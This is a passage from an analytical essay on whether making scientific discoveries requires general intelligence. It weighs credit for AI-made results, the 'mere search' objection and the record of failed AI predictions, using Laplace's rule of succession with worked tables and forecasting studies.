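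They also reject the idea that a discoverer must have broad knowledge that carries over to new problems, which bears directly on the necessity claim. Bell Burnell's case gives them little support. She may have used little specialist knowledge, but she had general intelligence, which may have helped her see that the signal was worth pursuing. The packing rule is not decisive either, because it came from a language model trained on a large body of computer code, and people set the problem.

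A machine can be credited with a discovery without being given a prize. Duede and Friedman say explicitly that they are not proposing AI systems as scientists or Nobel laureates, so their position is consistent with the 2024 chemistry prize going to people.

In June 2025 RAND predicted that experts would argue about such cases for several years, with some calling an AI's ideas groundbreaking and others calling them obvious. It also predicted that it would be hard to establish afterwards how much credit the model deserved. The disputes over Google's co-scientist and Robin fit this description. The Riemann proof fits it less well, since nobody calls the result obvious or unimportant.

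The Riemann proof does not yet offer an idea that people can grasp and build on, which is the standard RAND set in advance. A critic who says so is not changing the standard after the fact. However, RAND offered it as a sign of understanding, not as a requirement for every discovery.

### What the word "search" leaves open

People also dismiss results by saying that the machine only searched. Searching is a way of looking for an answer, and it can end in a discovery or in nothing. Palaeontologists spent years searching rocks in the Canadian Arctic before they found *Tiktaalik*, a fossil intermediate between fish and four-legged animals, in 2004. Nobody thinks the search makes it less of a discovery. The paper that reported the packing rule evidently treats the two as compatible, since its title contains both "mathematical discoveries" and "program search".

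GPT-5's work on Erdős's problems can fairly be called search, but it wasn't discovery because other people had already published the solutions. The palaeontologists also searched, using their knowledge of evolution and geology to decide where to look. A critic can fairly point out when people make that decision for a machine. With halicin, for example, people chose which molecules the network would rank, and that is a much better reason to share the credit than the network's use of search.

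## How far the record should lower confidence in the claim

People once said that chess, Go, translation and vision would each require general intelligence, and several of those claims were wrong. The same claim about discovery therefore seems to deserve less trust. This argument is inductive, based on the poor record of similar claims rather than on how discovery works.

Kitano uses a version of this argument to defend his plan to test hypotheses in bulk. Early AI researchers widely believed that brute force would fail on problems as complex as chess, but Deep Blue and AlphaGo later succeeded with massive computing power and, in AlphaGo's case, machine learning. He then asks whether that lesson applies to science, since a hypothesis is much harder to describe and test than a move in a game.

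The blogger Scott Alexander gave a longer list in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), as a history of the AI effect. One example is the Winograd schema, which tests whether a machine can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The toy box did not fit in the pen because it was too big", "it" means the box, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the pen. In the 2010s several AI scientists said that no machine could pass this test without true understanding, and a GPT model then passed it easily.

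Alexander suggests three explanations for the effect and accepts all of them: intelligence is easier to imitate than people thought, people are too proud to credit machines with it, and it consists of parts that do not look intelligent up close. These explanations have different consequences for the necessity claim. If chess only seemed to need general intelligence, the claim failed for chess. But if people were too proud to recognize intelligence in machines, some of these machines may have had general intelligence all along, and their success would not refute the claim. That is hardly credible for Deep Blue, but it is possible for the language models that passed the Winograd test. So not every case on Alexander's list is a clear failure of the claim.

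### What studies of AI predictions found

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined a database of 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which gave a date for AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when it was made. Experts disagreed with one another about as widely as non-experts did, with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years respectively, excluding dates after 2100.

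These figures concern predicted dates, and the necessity claim does not predict one. Armstrong and colleagues put general claims about what AI requires in a separate category, such as Deutsch's view that it needs a new understanding of epistemology. They did not work out how often such claims turn out to be true. But their explanation for the poor date predictions probably applies here too. Experts judge badly when they get little feedback, and someone who says that discovery needs general intelligence may wait decades to learn whether they were right.

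Reasoning from a group of similar cases is known as the "outside view", and people who use it rarely explain why the cases belong together. It has made people both too optimistic and too pessimistic about AI. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which introduced the term "artificial intelligence", had often solved complicated problems by starting with simple models. They seem to have assumed that the same approach would work for language and abstraction, and they expected a significant advance on at least one such problem in a summer. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus instead saw a pattern of early successes leading to bold claims and then to disappointment. He was right that good chess programs were a long way off and that ambiguous language would be hard for computers, but he wrongly concluded that digital computers might be near their limits.

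Dreyfus was wrong to conclude from AI's run of disappointments that they would continue. Anyone who uses the inductive argument against the necessity claim could make the same mistake by concluding that the next sceptic is wrong because earlier ones were.

### A worked estimate

Suppose claims of this kind hold at some unknown rate, and that before looking at any cases every rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. If *k* out of *n* past claims held, the probability that the next one will hold is

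(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It averages all possible rates *p*, weighting each by *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), which is proportional to the chance of seeing that record if *p* were the true rate. With no cases, the rule gives 50%.

If all four claims failed, the probability that the next one holds is (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 17%. But one might count the claims about translation and vision as upheld, because general-purpose models now do those tasks best. The probability is then (2 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 50%, the same as with no record.

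| How translation and vision count | Claims upheld | Cases | Probability that the next claim holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 0 | 4 | 17% |
| Left out as unresolved | 0 | 2 | 25% |
| As half upheld each | 1 | 4 | 33% |
| As upheld | 2 | 4 | 50% |

Counting them in the claim's favour is too generous, because a general-purpose model can be the best at a task that a specialised system could also have mastered. Leaving them out seems fairest. But even 25% may be too low, because chess and Go are both board games that programs mastered using search. Counting the two games as one case gives (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 33%.

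The record also contains only four cases. Even if all four claims failed, there would be a 5% chance that more than 45% of such claims are true. If two of the four held, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 19% to 81%. The record may also over-represent the best-known failures, since people remember a famous expert's mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the early hype about AI came mainly from a few prominent voices.

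Armstrong and colleagues propose testing patterns like this one by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and seeing whether the pattern survives. Suppose companies had kept paying for systems that could only translate, and one of these were now the best translator. Someone who had counted two claims as upheld would count only one, and the estimate would fall from 50% to 33%. Translation itself would be no different, so the count partly depends on how companies chose to spend their money.

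### Discounting for dissimilarity

Laplace's rule treats discovery as one more case of the same kind. To allow for differences, one can give each past case a weight *w*, from 0 (irrelevant) to 1 (fully relevant). The formula becomes (*wk* + 1)/(*wn* + 2).

| How translation and vision count | Full weight | Half weight | Quarter weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 17% | 25% | 33% |
| Left out as unresolved | 25% | 33% | 40% |
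| As upheld | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Discounting the record because a laboratory is so unlike a chessboard only moves the estimate back towards 50%, the starting assumption. It weakens one argument against the necessity claim, but the claim still needs an argument in its favour.

How much the record should lower confidence in the claim depends on why specialised systems succeeded in chess, translation and vision. They mostly made up for a lack of understanding with practice or examples. A battery laboratory supplies far fewer of either, so a system there has to rely more on prior knowledge. The record should therefore count for less, but it should still count, because the necessary knowledge might all be about batteries, and a specialised system could then be enough.

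Proving a stated conjecture is much more like chess, so the record should keep most of its weight there. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), an essay by a mathematician, says AI has had a greater impact on mathematics than on any other science. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) goes further, saying AI can solve a typical research problem in any branch of mathematics 90% of the time, "so long as it is well defined".

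That figure seems to come from the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. The same paper reports much less success on a separate list of 49 open problems. By autumn 2026, ten of them had solutions, five by AI alone and five by people working with AI. So even in mathematics, AI's success on test questions overstates its success in research.

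Giving the record half weight seems reasonable for a search with a clear goal but slow tests, such as finding a better electrolyte. For a discovery that needs a new framework, even a quarter may be too much, because none of the four earlier tasks required one. With translation and vision left out, those weights put confidence in the claim at 33% and 40%. Nobody should take the exact figures seriously, but they show how quickly the effect of a short record shrinks when cases are dropped or given less weight.

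### "Never" and "only a general system"

The record is much stronger evidence against the idea that machines will never make major discoveries, because it does not matter there what kind of machine succeeded. Bar-Hillel said that no program could match a good human translator, and a language model that does so on ordinary texts counts against him as much as a specialised translation program would.

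Forecasters have also underestimated recent AI progress in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the domain experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind around 2054, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came about 28 years earlier.

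The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) made a bolder forecast, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, and this happened within a year.

Forecasters sometimes overestimate progress, as those in the 2022 tournament did for making hydrogen with renewable electricity and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Forecasts about AI are also sometimes accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But they were forecasting only a year ahead and could extrapolate from earlier scores. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes other forecasters who underestimated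 progress on AI benchmarks several years running, even after earlier surprises.

A current limit is therefore poor evidence of a permanent one. In May 2026, after an OpenAI model refuted Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, one contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) considered the idea that AI could not yet find proofs that would take a long series of hints. The contributor asked why this would still be true in two years, and bet that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked. Six months later, Lean confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had produced with Claude. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needed new ideas as well as hard work, so nobody could predict when it would be solved.

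None of this is much evidence about whether only a general system could make such discoveries. General-purpose models produced the main mathematical results of 2026, so someone who holds the necessity claim can accept all of them. The evidence against that claim still comes mainly from chess and Go. Sceptics have been very wrong about what machines can do, but that doesn't show they are wrong about what kind of machine it will take.

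### Judging an argument on its merits

Someone who believes the necessity claim can reply that a good argument about discovery should be judged on its merits, however earlier claims of this kind turned out. Armstrong and colleagues mention a Boeing engineer who said that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than one that held ten people. They also mention the law of conservation of energy, which implies that no perpetual motion machine will ever work. The engineer's mistake is no reason to doubt the law, and a thousand more failed predictions about technology would not be one either.

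This reply is correct, but no argument for the necessity claim is nearly as well supported as the conservation of energy. An opponent can add that the earlier claims also had plausible arguments. Hearst knew chess extremely well, and his argument fitted the evidence of the time. The 17% in the first calculation is therefore already an estimate for claims with plausible arguments, and another argument of similar quality is no reason to raise it.

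A better argument for the claim would raise its probability. A probability of 17% is the same as odds of 1 to 5. An argument of a quality four times as common among true claims of this sort as among false ones would raise the odds to 4 to 5, or a probability of 44%. A sufficiently good argument could easily outweigh the four cases in the record.

It is hard to tell whether a new argument is better than the earlier ones, since the people who made those also thought they were good. The defender has a fair answer, because Hearst's mistake is now fairly clear. He inferred what a chess program would need from how people play. Armstrong and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the Dartmouth conference, that human concepts are a very poor guide to how hard a task will be for a machine. An argument that discovery needs general intelligence because great scientists rely on insight or curiosity makes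 the same mistake, and the record is a good reason to distrust it.

An argument based on the task itself avoids the mistake behind the failed claims. Bar-Hillel's premise that translation requires knowledge of the world is true whether a person or a machine translates, which is why it outlasted his conclusion. The argument that a strange laboratory result could have almost any cause is also about the task. It therefore deserves more weight than the record of failed claims would suggest, although it most directly supports a need for wide knowledge rather than general intelligence.
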